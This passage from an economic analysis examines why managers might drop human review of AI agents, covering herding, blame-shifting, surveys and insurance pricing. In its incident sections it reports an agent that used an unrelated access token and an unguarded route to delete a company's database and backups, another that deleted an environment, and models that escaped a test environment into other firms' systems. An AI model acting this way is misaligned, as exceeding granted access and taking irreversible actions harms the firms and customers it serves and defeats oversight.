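But the case doesn't fit the theory neatly, because much of the pressure to cut costs came from senior executives, and some site managers resisted cuts that would have improved their short-term results. In 1999 BP's chief executive told its businesses to reduce their cash costs by at least 25% within three years. The head of one refinery thought the target unsafe and refused to meet it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in one year, including cuts to maintenance and inspection staff, training and fire drills. In late 2004 senior executives asked for another 25%. Texas City's leader argued that this was too much and got less than half of the cut reversed.

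BP's chief executive, John Browne, did not have an especially short horizon either. He had run the company since 1995 and was still running it when the refinery exploded. His long tenure did not lead him to protect the refinery's budget, perhaps partly because the reports that reached senior executives focused on injuries and left out serious failures at the plant.

Turnover can also make a workplace more dangerous without anyone acting selfishly. The consultants found that attempts to improve safety at Texas City did not outlast the managers who began them. In 2003 managers proposed a five-year, $150 million programme to repair the refinery's infrastructure, and even a conscientious manager who leaves after a year can't complete such a programme.

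An insurer that often changes managers could lose human review in the same way. A new head of claims might not know why her predecessor kept it, or which of the agent's mistakes the reviewers had caught. Good records might solve that problem, but paying her differently would not.

### What could restrain a departing manager

Managers who own shares can lose money today from a future failure if investors see the danger. Dropping review makes the insurer worth 40 million dollars less, so a chief executive with 1% of the shares would lose 400,000 dollars as soon as investors found out, even if she planned to retire that month. But investors wouldn't learn this from the accounts. In the vesting study, the link between vesting and lower investment was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have a stronger reason to look beyond current earnings. A fall in the share price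 would do little to deter a head of claims whose bonus is in cash.

A failure can also hurt a manager's reputation after she leaves. The head of claims in the earlier example, who would personally lose 1.5 million dollars from a failure during her tenure, might also find it harder to get another job or a board seat if a failure came in the seven years after her departure. If nobody restores review in the meantime, dropping it adds 25 percentage points to the chance that the first failure comes in those seven years. She would then keep review if such a failure would cost her more than about 715,000 dollars, a little under half of her loss from a failure during her tenure.

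That is a plausible sum for a manager of 45 but probably not for one about to retire. Edmans and colleagues found that the link between vesting and investment was generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have more of their careers left to protect. This suggests that reputation restrains some of them, though the evidence is indirect because younger executives may differ in other ways. How much a failure damages a reputation also depends on whether other firms were taking the same risk.

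A former manager can also say that her successors had years to bring the reviewers back. Outsiders may never connect her with the decision. The Chemical Safety Board traced the decline of the Texas City refinery through more than a decade of budget cuts, but its report mostly identifies the managers involved by job title.

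## Following competitors and sharing the blame

How much a failure damages a manager's career depends partly on what other firms were doing. Suppose the insurer's head of claims, who will leave in three years, would lose 3 million dollars in pay and prospects if she alone had dropped human review and a disaster followed. If most competitors had dropped it too, she could say she had followed normal practice, and she would lose only 1 million. Either way, dropping review earns her 480,000 dollars in bonuses and raises the chance of a failure before she leaves by about 20 percentage points.

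If she is the only one to drop review, her expected cost is about 600,000 dollars, so she keeps it. Once most competitors have dropped it, her expected cost falls to about 200,000 dollars, so she drops it too. Her agent is no safer than before, and the insurer still loses an average of 4 million dollars a year.

### Why agreeing with others looks like ability

In economics, "career concerns" are a manager's interest in how a decision affects her reputation and future pay. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that career concerns can lead managers to copy each other's investments even when their own good information points the other way.

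In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each manager is either able or poor, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each gets a private hint about whether the investment will succeed. The hint is informative if the manager is able and noise if the manager is poor. Two able managers get the same hint because they pick up the same information, but the hints of two poor managers are unrelated. Afterwards, employers see both decisions and the result, and revise their opinion of each manager.

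Suppose half of all managers are able, the investment has a 50% chance of succeeding, and an able manager's hint is right 80% of the time. If both managers act on their hints, employers should judge the second manager as follows.

| Result | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Only the second was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only the second was wrong | 13% |

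Being wrong alone is so damaging because two able managers would never disagree. When two managers do disagree, at least one must be bad at the job, and the result suggests it is the one who was wrong. When both are wrong, they may be able managers who had the same bad luck.

If the second manager's hint contradicts the first manager's decision, the two hints cancel out, and she thinks success and failure are equally likely. If she follows her own hint, her reputation will be either 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If she copies the first manager, employers who realise this will learn nothing about her and leave her at 50%, so she copies. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. They add that any later managers will copy too, so a whole industry can end up acting on one person's hint.

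Keynes had made a bolder claim in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Boards and committees, he wrote, think a long-term investor rash if he succeeds and show him little mercy if he fails, so the worldly view was that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." In the table, succeeding alone is slightly better than failing together. But if able managers' hints were right only 60% of the time, the second manager would be at 57% after failing together and 40% after succeeding alone. Keynes's remark should therefore hold best where even able people can predict very little, as with a failure expected once in ten years.

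Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would herd only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that this holds only in special cases like the one above, where success and failure start out equally likely. If success starts out more likely, a manager who wants to look like a good forecaster will often bet on success regardless of her own hint.

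This makes the theory easier to apply to human review. Without review, the insurer has a 74% chance of going three years without a disaster, so even a head of claims who has noticed worrying faults in the agent can expect that her warning will probably look mistaken by the time she leaves. She also has little chance of being proved right, because an insurer that keeps its reviewers may never find out what its agent would have done without them. The model, by contrast, assumes that everyone eventually learns how the investment turned out, even if a manager declined it.

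### Copying others for what they know

A manager may also copy competitors because she thinks they know something she doesn't. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe investors who decide one after another. Each has a private hint and sees earlier investors' decisions but not their hints. If the first two invest, the third should invest even if her own hint is bad, because their decisions outweigh it. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, so she is in the same position and invests too, as does everyone after her.

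Economists call it an information cascade when people copy earlier decisions instead of relying on their own information. If each investor's hint is right 55% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, hardly better than the 45% error rate of one investor acting alone. So if thirty insurers have dropped review, it could be that only two used their own judgement and the rest copied them.

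Investors in a cascade want to make the right decision, so they would benefit if everyone published what they knew. A little new evidence can also break a cascade, because little evidence started it. But the head of claims in the running example already knows the true failure rates, so more evidence would not change her mind. She might decide differently if the board refused to accept "everyone was doing it" as an excuse.

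Firms can also drop review at the same time without copying each other, perhaps because a supplier has sold them all a much better agent. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding using records of decisions alone. Comparing people who have different amounts to lose helps. In 1999, Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that younger mutual fund managers, who were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results, held more conventional portfolios than older managers. Career concerns would explain this, although younger managers may have other reasons to invest conventionally.

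*Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (Rajan, 1994) applies a similar idea to lending. In Rajan's theory, bank managers with short horizons keep lending to struggling borrowers while other banks report good results, because admitting losses when other banks are not would hurt their reputations. When a shock hits many borrowers at once, banks can admit losses with less embarrassment, and they tighten credit together. Rajan supports the theory with evidence from New England's banking crisis in the early 1990s.

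If insurers behaved like these banks, they would drop human review one after another in good years and restore it together after a well-known disaster. Fading memories of past disasters would produce much the same pattern, so the timing alone would not reveal the cause.

### Where the tipping point lies

As long as few firms have dropped human review, the fear of standing out discourages others from dropping it. Concern for reputation can also hold back other uses of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour platform that randomly varied whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on AI. When evaluators could see this, workers relied on AI less and performed worse. They feared that following its advice would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. However, these workers were only deciding whether to take advice, a smaller step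 than letting an agent act unchecked.

To find the point at which this fear starts to discourage review, suppose the insurer has ten competitors. The head of claims would lose 3 million dollars from a failure if no competitor had dropped review. That loss would shrink by 250,000 dollars for each competitor that had, down to a minimum of 1 million.

| Competitors without review | Her loss from a failure | Expected cost of dropping review | Her decision, with a bonus of $480,000 |
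|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $603,000 | Keep |
| Two | $2.5 million | $502,000 | Keep |
| Three | $2.25 million | $452,000 | Drop |
| Eight or more | $1 million | $201,000 | Drop |

She will drop review once three competitors have. If all eleven insurers have managers like her and two of them drop review for reasons of their own, the other nine will keep it, but if a third does too, the remaining eight will follow, costing those eight a combined 32 million dollars a year. Once everyone has dropped review, she won't restore it until at least eight of her ten competitors have.

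If the insurer paid her 1% of the saving instead of 2%, she would wait much longer, until eight competitors had dropped review. Mild disaster myopia has the opposite effect. If she estimated the failure rate without review at 0.08 instead of 0.10, her expected cost of going first would be about 465,000 dollars, and she would drop review before anyone else. Even at 0.08, she would know that the decision was bad for the insurer.

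Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that managers have an extra reason to copy their peers if their pay depends on how they compare with those peers. Suppose the insurer pays her a bonus only if its claims-handling costs are no higher than its competitors' average. She gets no larger bonus for dropping review first, but she may lose her bonus if competitors drop it and she is slow to follow.

Following others also protects her more if the firms fail together. If a fault in a shared model hit all eleven insurers in the same month, nobody would single her out. If only her agent failed, the board could point to ten competitors that had taken the same risk without a disaster. She could reply that they had been lucky, and she might be right, but that would be harder to argue.

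### Executives who fear for their jobs over AI

So far, the head of claims loses only her bonus by keeping review. She could also lose her job if the board thinks she is slow to use AI. If dismissal would cost her 3 million dollars, an extra 5% chance of it would be enough to make her drop review first. Surveys suggest that many executives feel this kind of pressure, although most of the surveys come from companies that sell AI or advise on it.

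The software company Dataiku commissioned several of these surveys from the Harris Poll. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), 74% of about 500 chief executives in the United States and Europe said they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI. In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 80% of 900 chief executives thought their jobs would be at risk by the end of 2026. The rise may not be real, because the second survey added four countries in Asia and the Middle East. The press release also gives inconsistent figures for the share of chief executives under pressure from their boards to show results, with 62% in one place and 67% in another.

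As Fortune (2025) noted, Dataiku sells AI software to companies, so it benefits if executives believe that moving slowly is dangerous. The answers are also hard to interpret. In 2026, 75% expected a fellow chief executive to lose the job over a failed AI strategy or crisis, but fear of a failed strategy is a reason to drop human review, while fear of a crisis is a reason to keep it. And although 56% thought their competitors had stronger AI strategies, 65% worried more about investing too much than too little, which is hard to reconcile with being desperate to catch up.

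Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 640 chief executives for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). Half said their job stability depended on getting AI right. But when asked how they felt about investing in it, only 26% of those in Britain chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind", while 44% were confident that AI would pay off. In the United States the figures were 23% and 52%, and in India 3% and 76%. By their own account, most of these executives aren't following the crowd, though some may not want to admit that they are.

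Executives may worry more about themselves than about their companies. *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior executives in the United States and Canada by ADAPTOVATE, a consultancy. In the survey, 83% said that their ability to expand the use of AI already affected their performance evaluations and job security, while 61% worried that failing to embed AI within two years could be fatal to the business. The gap is suggestive, but it is much easier to agree that something affects your job than that it could destroy your company.

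Many firms also keep spending on AI that has yet to pay off. *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 350 chief executives by the advisory firm Teneo. In the survey, 68% planned to spend more on AI in 2026, although fewer than half of AI projects had earned back their cost. BCG found that only 6% of organisations would cut back if their AI investments didn't produce the results they wanted within a year. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports that only 12% of chief executives said AI had both cut costs and raised revenue.

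*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit. That had barely changed from 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), even though more firms were using AI on a large scale. Yet 60% expected their organisations to invest more over the next year. McKinsey sells advice on AI, which gives it no obvious reason to understate the returns.

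This evidence doesn't prove that firms are copying one another. A firm can reasonably invest for several years before it earns anything, as it would with a new factory. Seppä, Berthion and colleagues (2026) say in a BCG report, *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution*, that AI rarely breaks even within 12 months. Nearly nine in ten of the 152 chief executives they surveyed already saw some benefit in particular areas. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. AI agents are also improving so fast that last year's returns are a poor guide to next year's.

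A survey could better separate sensible investment from imitation by asking executives how much they would spend if their competitors spent half as much. The answers would still be about spending on AI, which is different from dropping human review. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the few organisations with large profits from AI were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check its output.

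The pressure for measurable results is more directly relevant, because a firm that dismisses its reviewers can measure the saving immediately, while most benefits of AI are hard to trace to a line in the accounts. In Teneo's *Vision 2026 CEO and Investor Outlook Survey*, more than half of the 400 institutional investors expected new AI projects to pay off within six months, but only 16% of chief executives at the largest companies thought that was achievable. An executive who has to satisfy such investors may find few other savings that arrive within six months.

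### Blaming the reviewer or the supplier

An executive can also protect herself by making sure someone else takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

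Uber's fatal 2018 crash is a partial example. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore responsibility because she hadn't been watching the road, but nobody faced charges for removing the second operator.

Experiments suggest that observers often blame the person nearest to the failure. In a 2020 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more. A disaster under cursory review would be similar, since the agent would make the error and the reviewer would miss it.

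Delegating to another person can also shift blame. In a 2012 study by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one player could divide some money or hand the decision to a second player, and those who received an unfair share could punish the others. When the second player had made the unfair choice, the recipients mostly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated. Both studies involved volunteers with little at stake, while a board investigating a loss of 150 million dollars would have more time and better information.

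Technology executives are less confident of avoiding blame. Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025) describes another Dataiku survey, in which data leaders said that chief information officers and chief data officers were more likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI (56%) than credited for gains (46%). The respondents were describing their own profession, so they may have exaggerated the unfairness.

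Blaming a supplier works less well when the supplier's other customers handle the same failure better. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at several airlines. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and later sued it, but Delta had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days while its main rivals recovered sooner. The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta.

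If the head of claims can blame a reviewer, she has a reason to keep human review but less reason to make it work. Suppose the insurer's reviewers have become careless, so the failure rate is 0.06. Making them careful again would cost 3 million dollars a year and prevent 6 million in expected losses. Her bonus falls by 2% of any added cost, so she would lose 180,000 dollars over three years, while the chance of a failure in that time would fall by about 11 percentage points.

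If she would lose 3 million dollars from a failure, that reduction is worth about 320,000 to her, and she will pay for the repair. If the board would mostly blame the reviewer who approved the payments, so that she would lose only 1 million, the reduction is worth about 106,000 and she will leave the reviewers as they are. She won't dismiss them, because without a reviewer to blame she would again lose 3 million, and the bonus for dropping review is too small to make up for that. The insurer keeps paying 8 million dollars a year for a check that protects her more than it protects the company.

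## What firms have done with human review of AI agents

A manager may keep human review despite having personal reasons to drop it or underrating the danger of doing so. What firms have done with AI agents should show whether managers act on these pressures, but most of that evidence comes from surveys and news reports from 2025 and 2026.

### What would show that firms underrate rare failures

A firm gives a rare automation failure too little weight if it removes human review when a fair estimate, based on the evidence available at the time, would justify keeping it. The number of firms that removed review doesn't show how many made this mistake. Suppose 100 insurers each spend 8 million dollars a year on review, half have careful reviewers and half have cursory ones, and 40 insurers drop review. All 40 were right if their reviewers were cursory, but if their reviewers were careful, each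 is losing an average of 4 million dollars a year.

Researchers could learn more from a survey that asked each firm for the numbers in the running example: the yearly saving, the loss from a failure, and the failure rate with and without review. If keeping review was the better choice by a firm's own numbers but the firm had dropped it anyway, its managers either had other incentives or had never made the calculation. If removing review was the better choice by the firm's numbers but outside testers found a much higher failure rate than the firm had reported, the firm was probably mistaken about the risk.

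The surveys published in 2026 did not directly measure whether firms neglect rare losses when they remove review, so the evidence is indirect. One clue is where firms drop review first. A firm that gives rare losses their proper weight will start where mistakes do little damage or are easy to undo, while a firm that neglects them will start where it can save the most in wages. Another clue is whether the firm had good evidence that its agent could work alone.

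Many firms may not have had a long record of how their current AI model behaves. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Each replacement makes a firm's earlier record less informative. Among those who had changed models, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, which suggests that the new models often behaved differently.

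Measuring an agent's work is also hard. In *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals in one survey used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output. Diagnosing a fault is less dangerous than fixing it unsupervised, but a firm that can't tell good diagnoses from bad ones has little basis for letting agents make fixes without review.

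### Three months of survey answers

VentureBeat also asked firms whether they let agents make changes to live software without a person's approval, relying only on automated tests. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents either allowed this for certain changes or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

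An earlier survey provides a third figure. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports 66% for June.

| Survey | Respondents | Allow or plan some changes without review | Had an agent or AI feature pass tests, then fail customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The July and August samples were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 19-point fall between random samples, but differences between these two groups might explain it. The August group included more people with the final say over buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but that particular difference doesn't explain the fall, because the figure fell even further among such people at firms with agents, from 88% to 61%.

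The later figures leave out firms without agents, but the June figure may include them, which makes a trend harder to see. If June also leaves them out, the fall from June to August is only 10 points, which could easily be chance, and July may have been unusually high. If June includes them, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is 19 points. In both cases, the share of firms preparing to allow some unreviewed changes fell more than the share already allowing them, and a plan is easier to change within two months than a working system. In June, 34% already allowed such changes and 33% were preparing to. In August, the figures were 32% and 24% for firms with agents, or 27% and 20% for all firms.

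The fall could also be a reaction to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. If that frightened the respondents, their caution might fade, as it did among firms that had escaped a hurricane. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause.

The 32% of firms that already allowed unreviewed changes did so only for specific agents or changes that they considered low-risk, which suggests that they still review riskier ones. This is sensible, and it helps to explain why two-thirds of firms in June allowed or planned unreviewed changes even though only 5% fully trusted the automated tests. A firm doesn't need to trust a test fully if it can easily reverse the change. The danger is that it may be wrong about which changes are low-risk.

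One result from the July survey is harder to explain this way. According to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), 85% of the firms whose agents had passed tests and then failed customers were moving to take people out of decisions about releasing changes. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* adds that these firms trusted automated tests less than other firms did. Even so, they were more willing than other firms to rely on the tests alone.

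One explanation is that these firms had survived their failures and concluded that failures were tolerable, much as people do after near misses. Another is that firms with many agents have more failures and also more to gain from automation. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the group was small, at about 53 of 108 respondents (49%). The increase in trust found by July's survey is even less certain, because the share who fully trusted automated tests rose from 5% to 13%, or from about eight people to 14.

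Other surveys find that failures are common, but their sponsors often sell a remedy. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a study by BSI, a standards body that sells certification. Three in four businesses in the study had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and fewer than half had a formal process for managing such incidents. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (University of Georgia) covers a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications software company. In that survey, 74% of respondents' organisations had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing AI agent, most often because it had exposed customer data.

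Among organisations with the most developed rules for governing AI, the figure was 81%. They may have been better at noticing problems, or they may have written the rules because they'd had more problems. If Sinch's figures are even roughly right, many firms reverse their decisions about agents. But "AI failure" can mean anything from a rude chatbot to a serious data leak, and neither survey shows how often firms had removed a human check beforehand.

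### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Jeremy Crane, its founder and chief executive, had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when its login details didn't match.

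According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent then searched for another way in and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave it full control over the company's storage at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent took nine seconds to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch, along with the live database and the backups stored there.

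Nobody had to approve the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as writing afterwards that there was "no confirmation step." Railway normally delayed deletions, but the agent had used an older route into the system that lacked this safeguard. The agent also did not follow the safety rules Crane's company had written for it.

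The disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's customers temporarily lost three months of reservations and records of new customers. Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere and restored the data within 30 minutes after Crane reached its chief executive. Without those backups, a small firm could have lost its business.

Railway then extended its 48-hour delayed-delete policy to the older route and the backups, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay provides some of the protection a reviewer would, because a person has two days to stop a deletion, but only if somebody notices it. Crane wanted a stronger rule requiring a person to confirm any destructive action in a way that an agent could not imitate.

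The case is some evidence of a mistaken belief. Crane bore the risk and kept the savings, so a short managerial horizon is a poor explanation. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," and added that people using these tools don't fully understand the risks. He said this after the event, when he had reason to blame his suppliers. He also hadn't removed a check, because the route the agent took had never had one. He remained "extremely bullish" on AI and said he would keep using it every day.

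### Two disputed failures at Amazon

Larger firms have had similar trouble, though they sometimes dispute reporters' accounts of the cause. In December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of what people told the Financial Times. These people said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes without human intervention, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

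Amazon blames the outage on user error in setting up access controls, and says it could have happened with any tool. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries. Even so, the company began requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents.

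Whatever the cause, no second person was checking the work, and Amazon added that check after a failure that did little harm. A firm can reasonably accept a foreseeable failure if it does almost no harm, but it would be more worrying if the same arrangement had covered more important services. Amazon was also pressing its engineers to use Kiro and wanted 80% of them using it each week, according to Tech Edition's *Amazon AI tool linked to reported 13-hour AWS outage*.

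*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that safeguards for the use of generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

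Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval rules for engineers using AI. It says that in that incident an engineer followed bad advice that the AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

If that is right, the failure happened with a person in the loop but no check on the advice itself. Amazon says it has updated its guidance. The company had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October, but neither account establishes that the layoffs removed anyone who would have caught the error.

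### Firms that kept review

Many firms haven't tried to do without human review. In VentureBeat's August survey, 35% of all respondents ruled out unreviewed changes for the foreseeable future, and another 16% worked at firms with no autonomous agents. Asked which area of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, slightly more than chose any other area. These answers don't show how much they would spend.

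These firms could also be making the opposite mistake of requiring too much review. The question was about certain changes, and some software changes are so minor and easy to reverse that requiring approval for every one costs more than it saves. Firms that keep review also can't be sure it works. Aquino cites a study by the Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers checked documents less carefully when they believed an "AI employee" had written them. *Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026) similarly warns firms against treating human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard.

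Slow adoption is weaker evidence of caution. Fortune (2025) reported in September that AI use had begun to fall among large American firms, and quoted Kelly Monahan of the Upwork Research Institute: "humans are coming back into the loop". Upwork runs a marketplace for freelance workers, so its business would benefit from such a shift. Fortune also mentioned an MIT survey in which 95% of large companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A firm that gives up on AI because it doesn't pay may never have considered the risk of a rare disaster.

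### AI developers that accepted delay

The companies that build the most advanced AI have sometimes slowed down for safety. Like keeping human review, slowing down means giving up something now to make a disaster less likely.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training was continuing, but OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, were still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's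 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened its network restrictions and added continuous security testing. Help Net Security reports that it applied the strictest controls to its Astra models and other cyber-related work, because those models might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability. A company that took the largest possible losses seriously would tighten controls in these areas first.

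The pause followed an incident, and Altman's remark fits the availability heuristic. People had warned for years that models might escape from tests, but he felt the danger only when it happened. Still, OpenAI did not treat a near miss as a success, since it responded to breaches far less harmful than the disasters it fears.

It is unclear how much the pause set OpenAI back. Smaller-scale training continued, so the company may have lost little progress, and even managers who underrated the risk might have accepted that loss. Keeping its largest runs on hold could have set it back more.

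On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI and stronger safety oversight. Plumb reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then expressed support for greater caution. A company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by carrying one out, so these statements are weak evidence of how much weight the companies give to the risk of a disaster.

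Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, instead of companies deciding case by case. He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

### Correcting small failures and missing large ones

Much of this conduct looks like trial and correction, which works well when failures are small and frequent. Suppose the insurer drops review only for claims under 500 dollars, to save 1 million dollars a year. It expects ten extra faults a year at 50,000 dollars each, but the true number is thirty. In the first three months, it will save 250,000 dollars and lose about 375,000 to seven or eight faults. It can then restore review, with a net loss of about 125,000 dollars. Learning about the 150-million-dollar failure in the same way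 would take ten years on average and cost the full 150 million.

Amazon's peer review, Railway's delayed deletions and the agents that Sinch's respondents withdrew all fit this pattern. The fall in VentureBeat's August figure, if it is real, also fits, since more respondents reported failures that month. None of these cases clearly shows a firm removing review when a fair estimate of the risk of a rare disaster would have justified keeping it.

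The evidence that firms give rare disasters too little weight is more suggestive than direct. Crane believed he had protection that he lacked, many IT staff can't measure the quality of their agents' work, and in July the firms that had seen tests fail were the most willing to rely on them. Underweighting could explain each of these, but each also has a more innocent explanation.

Surveys like these would probably not detect the mistake even if it were common. In August, about 38 of VentureBeat's respondents worked at firms that already allowed some unreviewed changes. If each of those firms had the insurer's annual failure rate of 0.10, only about four would have a disaster in a year, and the survey would put them in the same category as firms whose chatbot had given a customer a wrong answer.

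Small failures may also be helping firms avoid large ones for now. A firm that restores review because its agent keeps making minor mistakes will also catch some faults that could have caused a disaster. As agents improve, minor mistakes will become rarer and firms will have less reason to check. If they then drop review from large payments as readily as from small ones, without new evidence about the worst failures, that will be much stronger evidence that they give those failures too little weight.

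## Whether insurers supply the missing price

An insurance premium could make a company pay this year for the risk of a disaster that may be ten years away. The insurer in the running example would be buying cover against failures of its own AI agent, so in this section "the firm" means that company and "insurer" means the company that sells it cover.

If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is 3 million dollars a year while employees review the agent's payments and 15 million once they stop. Dropping human review then saves 8 million but adds 12 million to the premium, so the firm is 4 million worse off in the first year even if nothing goes wrong. An insurer would also charge for its own costs and profit. If these make up a quarter of the premium, the premium rises from 4 million to 20 million when review ends, and the firm is 8 million worse off.

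Such a premium would work whatever the manager's reason for neglecting the failure. A manager who thinks the failure rate without review is 0.07 would still pay a premium based on 0.10, and one who plans to leave in three years would pay it in each of those years. But the premium has to come out of the manager's own budget. If head office pays it, the head of claims can still report a saving of 8 million and collect her bonus.

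### What the insurer must know and cover

The insurer needs a fairly good estimate of the failure rate, because the premium outweighs the saving only if the insurer thinks dropping review adds more than 0.053 failures a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that multiplies the likely cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many customers failing together. Because claims records are scarce and soon out of date, the paper proposes estimating the probability from tests of the customer's own system. Such tests work better for common failures than for rare ones. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this kind of insurance.

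The insurer must also be able to see whether review takes place. Suppose half of its customers have dropped review and it can't tell which, so it charges everyone the average expected loss, 9 million dollars a year. A firm that then drops review saves 8 million a year, pays the same premium and leaves the insurer to bear the loss from a disaster. Economists call this moral hazard. The same decision would cost an uninsured firm a net 4 million a year on average, so insurance priced without regard to review is worse than no insurance. A firm with careful reviewers would spend 17 million a year on review and insurance, compared with an average of 11 million on review and losses if it went uninsured. If such firms cancel their insurance, the insurer is left with the riskier customers, which is called adverse selection.

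Insurers currently know very little about how their customers use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers "are remote to insureds' use of AI". Trout and colleagues want underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to offer cover, to ask how much human oversight an AI agent gets and ideally how often reviewers override it. They add that customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, and that an annual form captures only one moment. A firm with careful reviewers and one with cursory reviewers would also both answer "yes" to a simple question about oversight, although their expected losses differ by $6 million a year.

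Continuous monitoring might help. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer could also plant errors in the agent's work and base the premium on how many the reviewers catch.

Finally, the policy has to cover most of the loss. The largest limits that CSIS lists for specialist AI policies are $25 million per customer at Armilla AI and $50 million at AIUC.

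| Most the policy would pay | Rise in premium when the firm drops review |
|---|---|
| $25 million (Armilla AI) | $2 million |
| $50 million (AIUC) | $4 million |
| $100 million | $8 million |
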